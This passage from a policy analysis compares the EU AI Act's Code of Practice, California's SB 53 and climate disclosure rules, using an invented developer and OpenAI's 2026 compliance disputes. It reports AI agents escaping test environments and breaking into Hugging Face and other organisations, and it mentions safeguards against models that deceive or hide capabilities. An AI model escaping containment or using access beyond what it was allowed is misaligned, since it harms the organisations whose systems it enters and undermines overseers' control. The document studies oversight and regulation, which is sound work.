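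The Code is much firmer about what follows from the decision. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as holding the model back, restricting access or recalling it. SB 53 has no such rule.

Safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them, for example by tricking a model into answering questions it should refuse. The Code suggests filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask, and releasing a new model first to vetted users. To protect the model from theft, Merrow must decide which attackers it needs to keep out and secure its systems against them. A model less capable than one anybody can already download is exempt from the security rules, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

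### The Model Report and who gets to read it

The Model Report applies the framework to one model. Merrow has to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which they no longer would be. It must also describe the limits of its safeguards and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Finally, it has to provide all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If Merrow reports that the model refused every dangerous request, an official can check the samples to see whether the requests were dangerous and the answers were refusals.

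| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Unredacted text, within five business days of its internal approval | A summary, where necessary |
| Model Report | Full text by the day of release, except for redactions that national security law requires | A summary, where necessary |
| Serious incident reports | A first report within 2 to 15 days | Nothing required |
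| Detailed test records and key decisions | On request | Nothing required |

If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. It must first send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The public could then be using a model before the regulator has seen the test results. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve a report, so a company can release a model without waiting for an answer.

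A company must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive information from them. Merrow could argue that a public summary would not make anyone safer. Independent researchers could reply that they cannot find mistakes in tests they know nothing about. The Code does not settle this disagreement. It also exempts models no riskier than one already judged safe from the requirement.

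Merrow also falls under SB 53, so it has to publish its framework anyway, with whatever redactions California allows. Together, the two laws let the public see the framework and let the regulator see the evidence behind it. A developer subject only to the EU law could publish far less.

### Outside testers, updates and incidents

Merrow's promise of four weeks of tests by an outside laboratory was optional under SB 53. The Code requires some outside testing before release by default, though it does not say for how long. It allows two exceptions (Samwald et al.), one for a model that is no riskier than one already judged safe and one for a company that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company must justify using either exception in its Model Report, and must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

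After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Merrow chooses these evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are valuable because an evaluator that fears losing access may hesitate to publish bad news.

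Merrow must review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works or that staff are not following it. The review must list every departure from the framework since the previous review and give the reasons. If the laboratory stopped after two weeks, Merrow must record that in the review. The Code does not require Merrow to send the review to the AI Office, but the office can ask for evidence that Merrow has kept its commitments.

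If Merrow instead changes its framework to promise only two weeks of tests, it must explain why and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The new version must still be state of the art, so the Code makes lowering standards somewhat harder than SB 53 does.

Model Reports need more frequent updates. If Merrow makes a deliberate change that undermines its case for the model's safety, such as giving the model new tools, it must update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable model at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

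The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

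The company must report an incident once it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Unlike SB 53, the Code would require Merrow to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody got hurt.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The act's duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" even now that it can use stronger ones.

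Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Merrow's maximum would be about $27 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission can fine a company for giving false or incomplete answers or refusing access to a model.

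These fines apply to breaches of the act, and the Code sets none of its own. If Merrow cuts short the tests its framework promises, California can treat this as a violation in itself. But the Commission would probably have to show that Merrow had failed in its duties under Article 55, although the broken promise would be good evidence of that failure.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it does not depend entirely on what companies choose to tell it.

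The Code's first hard case concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and how each company had changed its safety practices in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

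Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office has not yet announced a fine or a recall under these powers.

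An investigation would also have to establish whether the act covers the incidents. The act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes testing before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Code's commitments expressly cover development before a model reaches the market, but if the exemption applies, a company could break them without breaking the law that carries the fines. A ruling for the companies would leave a serious gap, since a model that escapes during a test can do damage even if it is never sold.

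The office may also lack the people to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups told EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Merrow's five random samples would help an official spot a badly designed test, but the official would still have to trust that Merrow chose them at random.

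The EU has not weakened these duties the way it weakened its climate rules, when the Omnibus I law deleted the duty to adopt climate plans. A separate package of amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Cornelißen confirms that the delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's powers to enforce them.

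### Should California accept the Code?

On 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was still debating SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Governor Newsom to let companies use their EU commitments to comply with state law. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) proposed that California consider a developer compliant if it had signed either a parallel framework such as the Code or a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency.

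OpenAI argued that this would avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules, which it said would help Chinese competitors because they were unlikely to obey state law. It also argued that national bodies can run tests a state cannot, especially those that need secret information or expertise in national security. This second argument has some force, since the AI Office gets test results and samples that SB 53 does not require anyone to send to California, and the Commission can demand access to the model itself.

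However, the proposal would have let a company qualify by signing the Code, even if it did not follow the Code. Even the EU does not treat following the Code as conclusive proof of compliance, yet OpenAI was asking California to accept a signature. If Merrow had signed the Code and then cut its tests short, California's attorney general would have had no case, and Californians would have had to rely on the EU to act. They might also have lost the public framework, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. A federal agreement could have offered even less, since the letter did not require it to include a published framework or any particular safeguards.

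METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code but also on SB 53, which suggests that a company could write one framework for both. The duplication worth reducing is that the company would still have two sets of deadlines and two authorities to answer to.

SB 53, signed seven weeks after the letter, does not accept a signature on the Code as compliance, but it lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. California could extend this approach to the Code and save Merrow some paperwork by letting it file its EU framework in Sacramento, provided that Merrow still had to publish the framework and the attorney general could still sue if Merrow failed to follow it.

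## The first year: what developers published and whether they followed it

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The best-documented test of that duty involves OpenAI. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, but under laws older than SB 53.

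### A dispute over one rule

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates how much serious harm a model could help to cause, and attaches safeguards to the higher ratings. In early February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" for cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but decided to assume that it had.

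The two sides disagreed about which safeguards this rating triggered. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special protections for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had broken both its own framework and SB 53.

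OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company reads it as requiring the extra protections only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

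Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence depends on weak tests. The company told Fortune that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it uses substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also assumed the worst when it could not be sure about the model's hacking ability, but when it was similarly unsure about autonomy, it concluded that the model lacked it and that no further safeguards were required.

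Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. In his view, OpenAI was blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

SB 53 would have let OpenAI rewrite the rule in its framework the day before the launch and publish its reasons afterwards. OpenAI instead put a remark in one model's system card, which is much less clear. It had to publish a revised framework with reasons if the remark changed what the framework meant, but not if the remark only explained what it had always meant.

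The act does not settle whose reading prevails when a framework is unclear. Suppose Merrow, the invented developer, promises four weeks of outside tests for every "major new model". It then releases a much stronger model without the tests and calls it an update. If a court accepts any sensible reading that Merrow offers afterwards, the promise binds Merrow to very little. In contract cases, courts sometimes read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Applying the same approach to safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly.

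Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern across the major developers, who seem to set commitments aside when they get in the way of releasing a model. An organisation that looks for violations will find more of them than a neutral observer would, and the GPT-5.3-Codex case is open to argument. But California dropped independent audits from the bill and has no agency that approves frameworks, so much of the everyday checking has fallen to groups like this one, which can see only what developers publish.

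### A second framework, written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework. CIO Dive reported that it was a response to SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. In its announcement, *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI described the document as applying parts of its existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations".

The framework's table of contents reflects both sets of rules. OpenAI sorts risks into the four categories that the Code requires every signatory to consider: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The heading "systemic risk acceptance determination" uses the Code's vocabulary, while "critical safety incident" is SB 53's term. Other sections cover advice from outside experts, responsibility for managing risk, and changes to the framework. At least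 one of the two regimes requires developers to address each of these topics.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) has capability thresholds for the same four risks and for advanced autonomy. It also has a change log, which helps readers see what the company has altered since the last version. Without one, readers have to compare the two versions line by line to find out whether a promise has been removed.

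OpenAI now has two frameworks, one older than SB 53 and one written to comply with it:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | Shows how its practices meet legal requirements |
| Ratings | Levels such as "High" and "Critical" | Tiers 1 to 3 in each of four categories |
| Loss of control | No assessment, according to the Midas Project | A category with its own tiers |
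| Safeguards | Depend on the level, with disputed wording for cyber risk | Depend on the tier |
| Ratings published for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Yes | No |

On paper, the newer document is more specific in at least one important respect, because it commits OpenAI to rating every new model for loss of control. This is some evidence against the fear that developers would write vaguer frameworks if they had a duty to follow them. But the added detail is probably due in large part to the Code, which requires both the loss-of-control category and the tiers.

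The four headings do not make OpenAI's standards strict, because a company could define its lowest tier so broadly that every model falls into it and still publish a document that looks complete. Two companies also don't represent the whole industry. To find out whether SB 53 made developers' promises stronger or weaker, a researcher would have to compare each developer's thresholds and safeguards before and after January 2026. Even then, the law's influence would be hard to separate from the Code's and from the rapid improvement of the models.

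### An incident below the reporting threshold

California took the position that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

This could happen because of how the act defines a critical safety incident. OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the act's thresholds for casualties and damage are far higher than anything reported here. The incident did not involve theft of a model's weights.

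The remaining rule applies only if there was both deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that gets out of a badly secured test environment has not necessarily deceived anybody. The episode arguably showed a higher risk of catastrophe, but without deception the rule would not apply.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. The incident supports the case for a broader reporting rule, such as the one in the EU's Code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, since that would have depended on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable and whether an auditor had noticed the weakness in time.

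A broader duty to report would also not have produced a quick report here, because OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. SB 53's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. The report might also have contained little useful information. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. If a developer reports promptly but has overwritten its logs, investigators may have only the report.

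The attack also revived the February dispute. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) reports that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models (models that work against their developers' intentions) when it used models on a large scale inside the company. Failing to apply these safeguards could violate SB 53 even if the attack was not reportable, because the duty to follow a framework does not depend on anyone getting hurt. The same would be true if the model never went on sale.

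### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that in August OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra, its next major model, came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company also introduced new monitoring that month, which was adding about 20% to its computing costs.

A company that revises its framework just as a model approaches the top of its scale may have learned from the attack that its old safeguards were inadequate, or it may want rules that its new model can pass. SB 53 allows both kinds of revision and requires a public justification for either, so a reader would have to compare the old and new thresholds to tell them apart. OpenAI still gave GPT-6 Astra the highest rating, "Critical", by September, meaning that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks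 by itself.

A few days after news of the rewrite, OpenAI called on California to strengthen its AI safety laws, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A year earlier, the company had asked the state to accept a signature on the EU's Code or a federal agreement instead.

The company may have changed its mind after seeing what its models could do. It also had a commercial reason to want a stricter law. If OpenAI is already paying for extra monitoring, a rule that makes its competitors pay too would cost it relatively little. That motive does not make the proposal bad, and a legislature that wanted to broaden the reporting rule could now quote a company the rule covers.

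### Three releases and no tiers

By September OpenAI had released three models since publishing its second framework: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the models' system cards mentioned the tiers or had sections matching the four categories. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times in the year.

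This allegation is simpler than the one in February, which depended on the meaning of a disputed rule. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the company says it will assess each new model in four categories and give it a tier in each. Outsiders could find none of the 12 ratings this required for three models.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with particular regulations. It had published ratings for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework.

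That answer works better for cybersecurity than for loss of control. A reader who knows that GPT-6 Astra is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity would learn little more from a tier. Loss of control had no rating that could substitute for a tier, since the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. The missing information therefore concerned the danger that had materialised in July.

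If OpenAI assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, it could also say that it had followed its framework. But SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, and catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI should therefore have summarised any assessment of GPT-6 Astra for that risk, and if it made no such assessment, it failed to do what its framework promised. This argument is weaker for harmful manipulation, because much of it would not fit the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

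If a court counted each release as one violation of SB 53, OpenAI would face up to $3 million in penalties. If it counted each missing tier, the maximum would be $12 million. A company that expects the lower figure might reasonably decide not to delay a launch, even if its system card would be late or incomplete.

The Midas Project could count the missing ratings only because OpenAI had promised something specific, so the case gives other developers another reason to be vague. Regulators can weaken that incentive by questioning vague frameworks too, but nobody in California is responsible for sending a vague framework back to its developer.

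### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance.

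SB 53 is not in that caption, and the opening paragraphs do not rely on it. It could still be relevant, because a claim of unlawful business practice can be based on a breach of another statute. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with "its own internal policies". This resembles the failure to follow a published framework that SB 53 penalises, although an internal policy is not necessarily part of such a framework.

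The state argues that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It alleges that the company removed protections from models during experiments while assuring the public that it strictly controlled them. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had already got out. The state blames a company culture of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

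California also argues that the attack was not an isolated case. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state says some of those agents reached employees' personal records. Few, if any, of these events would have been reportable under SB 53 unless someone was injured, so the count of more than 80 came from an investigation rather than from the law's reporting system.

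California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of "the full universe of incidents". The attorney general says the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a testing non-profit, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If so, a regulator investigating an incident may need the developer's logs, since no human may have been watching.

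Attorney General Bonta has not publicly explained why he chose the older laws, but he may have preferred them for two reasons. They fit the facts better, because the state can object to dangerous testing without showing that the testing could have killed more than 50 people or that OpenAI broke a particular promise. They also offer more useful remedies. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, whereas under the older laws Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the harm and give up money it gained from unlawful conduct.

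The state is seeking $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, far less than the $1 million maximum under SB 53. But a company that misleads the public can commit many violations. If a court counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum would be $250 million.

OpenAI objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory faces, and pointed to the technical report it had published since the attack. The first point has some support. In the same month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers to reports that several of these companies were investigating many similar events, and gives examples involving both Anthropic's and OpenAI's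 models.

However, the objection does not answer the state's main claims. If other developers also lost control of their models, that would be a reason to investigate them too, but it would not show that OpenAI had described its own testing accurately. None of the allegations has yet been proved in court.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so advocacy groups cannot directly enforce the act when a developer breaks its framework. The groups that sued are instead asking for a court order under the Unfair Competition Law. They may have to show that they suffered a loss of their own, as private plaintiffs generally must under that law.

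### Carnegie's advice on making the law work

Six days before the state sued, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. *Trust but Verify* presents the act as a response to a dilemma: legislators who regulate too early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence by letting developers design their own safety practices and making them disclose the results.

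Ziosi and colleagues write that the second half of the approach, verification, empowers government bodies to check what companies claim about risks and safeguards. That description is generous to California's SB 53, which does not give any agency routine access to models or test results. The attorney general says that when he subpoenaed OpenAI for such evidence, the company mostly sent documents that were already public.

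The guide recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and assessing developers, and the year's disputes support this. In February, nobody outside OpenAI could determine whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. In September, nobody could say how GPT-6 Astra would have scored for loss of control. California's new laws on AI auditors may supply people qualified to answer such questions, but developers don't have to hire them.

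Another recommendation is to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The state will have to decide how to triage reports, since collecting every minor fault could bury the important ones. After July, too few reports looks like the more urgent problem. A reporting rule for unauthorised access to other people's computers, whether or not anyone was injured, would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring OpenAI to report every strange chatbot answer.

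The report also recommends that California prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. Developers would probably use such a system internally before selling it, and perhaps never sell it. SB 53 requires public reports when a model is released, so they might arrive late or not at all. The state would then depend on confidential summaries about internal use, which developers normally send every three months. Three months could be a long time if models were improving each other quickly.

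Ziosi and colleagues stress that early decisions about which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be will shape the system for years. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so other states may copy California's decisions as well as its text. More detail might have prevented the argument in February about ambiguity in OpenAI's framework, if someone had asked the company to clarify its rule on cyber safeguards when it published the framework.

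Several contributors to the report now have a direct interest in the outcome. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't refute its advice, but they illustrate how few people know this field well. That makes it harder for a state to find assessors who are independent of the companies they assess.

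## What the climate and AI rules share and where they differ

Researchers have compared AI disclosure with climate disclosure, but mostly for large companies in general and not for AI developers' safety frameworks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) place AI disclosure today roughly where climate reporting was before 2017. In their account, companies first reported emissions and climate risks in inconsistent formats, and researchers measured what the companies published. The TCFD then supplied a common framework, and governments later made reporting compulsory.

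AI developers have not gone through those stages in that order. Within 20 months of the Seoul summit, California had moved from voluntary frameworks to a legal duty to follow them, before anyone had agreed on common measures. A mandate is also not always the last stage in climate rules, since the EU repealed Article 22 and Britain's regulator returned to comply or explain.

No published study appears to compare transition plans and safety frameworks duty by duty, so the comparison below is based on the texts of the six instruments.

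### Six instruments side by side

| | UK Taskforce framework | IFRS S2 | Revised ESRS E1 | Article 22 (repealed) | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a plan | Voluntary | No | No, but a company must admit it has none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish it | Voluntary | Information about any plan | Information about any plan | Through ESRS E1 | Yes | Summary, where necessary |
| Follow it | No | No | No | Yes, with best efforts | Yes | Yes |
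| Prescribed contents | 19 sub-elements | Assumptions, dependencies, resources, progress | Actions, funding, dependencies, locked-in emissions, progress | Five-yearly targets, actions, funding, management roles | Ten topics | Risk tiers, safeguards, forecasts, responsibilities |
| External benchmark | None | None | 1.5°C, for comparison | 1.5°C, as an aim | None | "State of the art" |
| Redaction | Company's choice | Some commercial opportunities | Trade secrets, classified and commercially harmful information | No rule in the article | Trade secrets, security, public safety | Almost none for the AI Office; more for the public |
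| Assurance | None | Left to national law | Limited | None; supervisors check the design | None | Internal, and external where appropriate |
| Updating | New plan every three years | Yearly report | Yearly report | Every 12 months | Yearly review; reasons within 30 days of a change | Yearly review; changes sent within five business days |
| Enforcer | None | National regulators, where adopted | National authorities | National supervisors | California's attorney general | European Commission, under the AI Act |
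| Penalty | None | Set by national law | Set by national law | Maximum of at least 5% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | None in the Code; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the act |

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own plan, which no climate instrument in the table currently requires of a company. If Tarrant Cement drops its switch to cleaner fuel, it has to report the change, whereas Merrow, the invented AI developer, breaks the law if it drops its four weeks of outside tests without first changing its framework.

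Signatories of the EU Code also promise to follow their frameworks, but they risk a fine only if they breach the AI Act as well. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, faces something like a comply-or-explain rule. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, quotes the European Commission as expecting such a company to explain how its own measures meet the act, for example by comparing them with the Code's. The company may also get more requests for information. It must still meet the act's requirements, however, whereas a British company can omit a climate disclosure if it explains why.

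The climate standards impose weaker duties than the AI rules but require more information about whether a company can do what it plans. According to the IFRS Foundation, the disclosures in IFRS S2 include how a company is paying for its response and what progress it has made on earlier plans. EFRAG's text of the revised ESRS E1 also requires an indicative range of future spending, and the emission cuts achieved and expected from each type of measure. SB 53 has no equivalent of either requirement.

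This difference probably arises because the two documents contain different kinds of promise. In a transition plan, Tarrant mostly promises to fit certain equipment by certain dates, while in a safety framework, Merrow mostly promises to add safeguards if a model becomes dangerous enough. Merrow can keep its promise for years without spending anything, as long as its models stay below the threshold. If the safeguards don't exist when a model crosses it, Merrow will have to delay the release, break the promise or rewrite it. Merrow's answers to questions about money and dependencies would show beforehand whether it is ready.

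### Eight questions about one promise

Suppose Merrow's framework contains this clause: "We will not deploy a model above threshold X without adequate safeguards." A reader can't tell from this firm-sounding clause where X lies, what would count as adequate, or whether anyone at Merrow is working on the safeguards.

The table shows how Merrow might answer if it had to explain the clause as thoroughly as a good transition plan would. X is the tier at which 40% of untrained people complete a harmless laboratory exercise with the model's help. Merrow's latest model scored 34%, or 44% with the safety margin added.

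| Question | Merrow's answer | Does SB 53 require it? | Does the Code require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | 40% on the laboratory exercise, including a 10-point margin | Partly: how Merrow sets and tests thresholds | Yes: a measurable tier |
| Trigger | A test before release or wide internal use | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | The chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Partly: governance practices, but no named role | Yes |
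| Budget | $6 million a year for tests and safeguards | No | Partly: adequate resources, but no total |
| Assumptions | Attackers will not obtain the model's weights | No | Yes |
| Dependencies | One outside laboratory, which also works for two rivals | No | Partly: conditions that would undermine the case for safety |
| Date | The next tier between March and December 2027; stronger safeguards by February | No | Partly: a forecast for the model, but no deadline for the safeguards |
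| Progress | Safeguards stop 92% of test attacks; the goal is 99% | Partly: steps taken, with each release | Partly: a yearly review of departures from the framework |

The Code requires much more than SB 53, including a description of the safeguards needed at each tier, so a signatory could not leave "adequate" completely unexplained. But neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a total budget, a list of dependencies, a deadline for the safeguards or a numerical measure of progress towards them.

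The missing answers can change how a reader judges the promise. Suppose the laboratory has one team, each test takes four weeks, and Merrow and its two rivals each release six models a year. The laboratory would need 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 weeks of testing in a 52-week year. Some tests will be late or shortened unless it hires a second team. Readers can't learn this from the clause, just as they couldn't learn from Tarrant's target of 7 Mt that it depended on a pipeline.

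According to Kodama and Chen, the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, so a promise of four weeks is only the recommended minimum. If every signatory followed that recommendation, a shortage of evaluators could affect the whole industry. A list of dependencies in each framework would let regulators anticipate the shortage.

The budget allows a similar check. If each outside test costs $800,000, six tests take $4.8 million of Merrow's $6 million and leave $1.2 million for building and improving safeguards. An expert could judge whether $1.2 million is plausible for that work. The Code requires the Model Report to describe the resources given to the model's testers, so the AI Office would have some of this information, but not necessarily what Merrow spends on the safeguards.

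A company required to disclose its dependencies could still answer vaguely. Merrow could write that it "depends on the availability of qualified third parties" without mentioning the laboratory's two other clients. But a duty to list dependencies would at least give a regulator grounds to ask for names.

### AI has no equivalent of a tonne

The most technical objection to the climate analogy is that AI developers have no common unit of measurement, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every cement works. Readers cannot compare Merrow's score of 34% with a rival's score on a different exercise, and neither score measures how likely an attack is.

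Saeri and colleagues cite British companies that cut their emissions by about 8% as evidence that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. Those companies reported tonnes, which managers can compare with their competitors' figures. AI managers could hardly do the same with today's test scores, which seriously weakens this argument for AI disclosure. The British result is no reason to expect an 8% reduction in AI risk, and nobody knows how to measure such a reduction.

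But disclosure can apparently work with less uniform measures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. It also cites a study in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. The mining figures are cruder than tonnes of emissions because a crushed hand and a broken neck both count as injuries, but readers still had something to count.

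Parts of AI safety can be measured too, such as days of outside testing, the share of test attacks that safeguards stop, or the time between an incident and its discovery. Developers can also compare a model with their own earlier ones if the test stays the same. EFRAG's revised text of ESRS E1 protects this sort of comparison for emissions by requiring a company to keep the same base year and baseline value unless there are significant changes to the target or to what the report covers.

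SB 53 has no similar rule. Merrow could lower its model's score from 34% to 20% by switching to a harder laboratory exercise, without making the model any safer. The law should not ban new tests, because old ones eventually become too easy for newer models. But Merrow could run both tests once on the same model and publish both results, so that readers could connect the old series of scores with the new one.

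Shared risk categories would also help, although they are not a unit of measurement. Saeri and colleagues used a list of 24 AI risks to examine 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. They found that 32% of the 100 largest did not acknowledge any of the risks, and estimated the share among the 1,000 largest at 62%. A company counted as acknowledging a risk even if it did nothing about it, so the list can identify companies that don't mention any of the risks, but it can't show whether the others are safe.

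### Yearly reports and monthly releases

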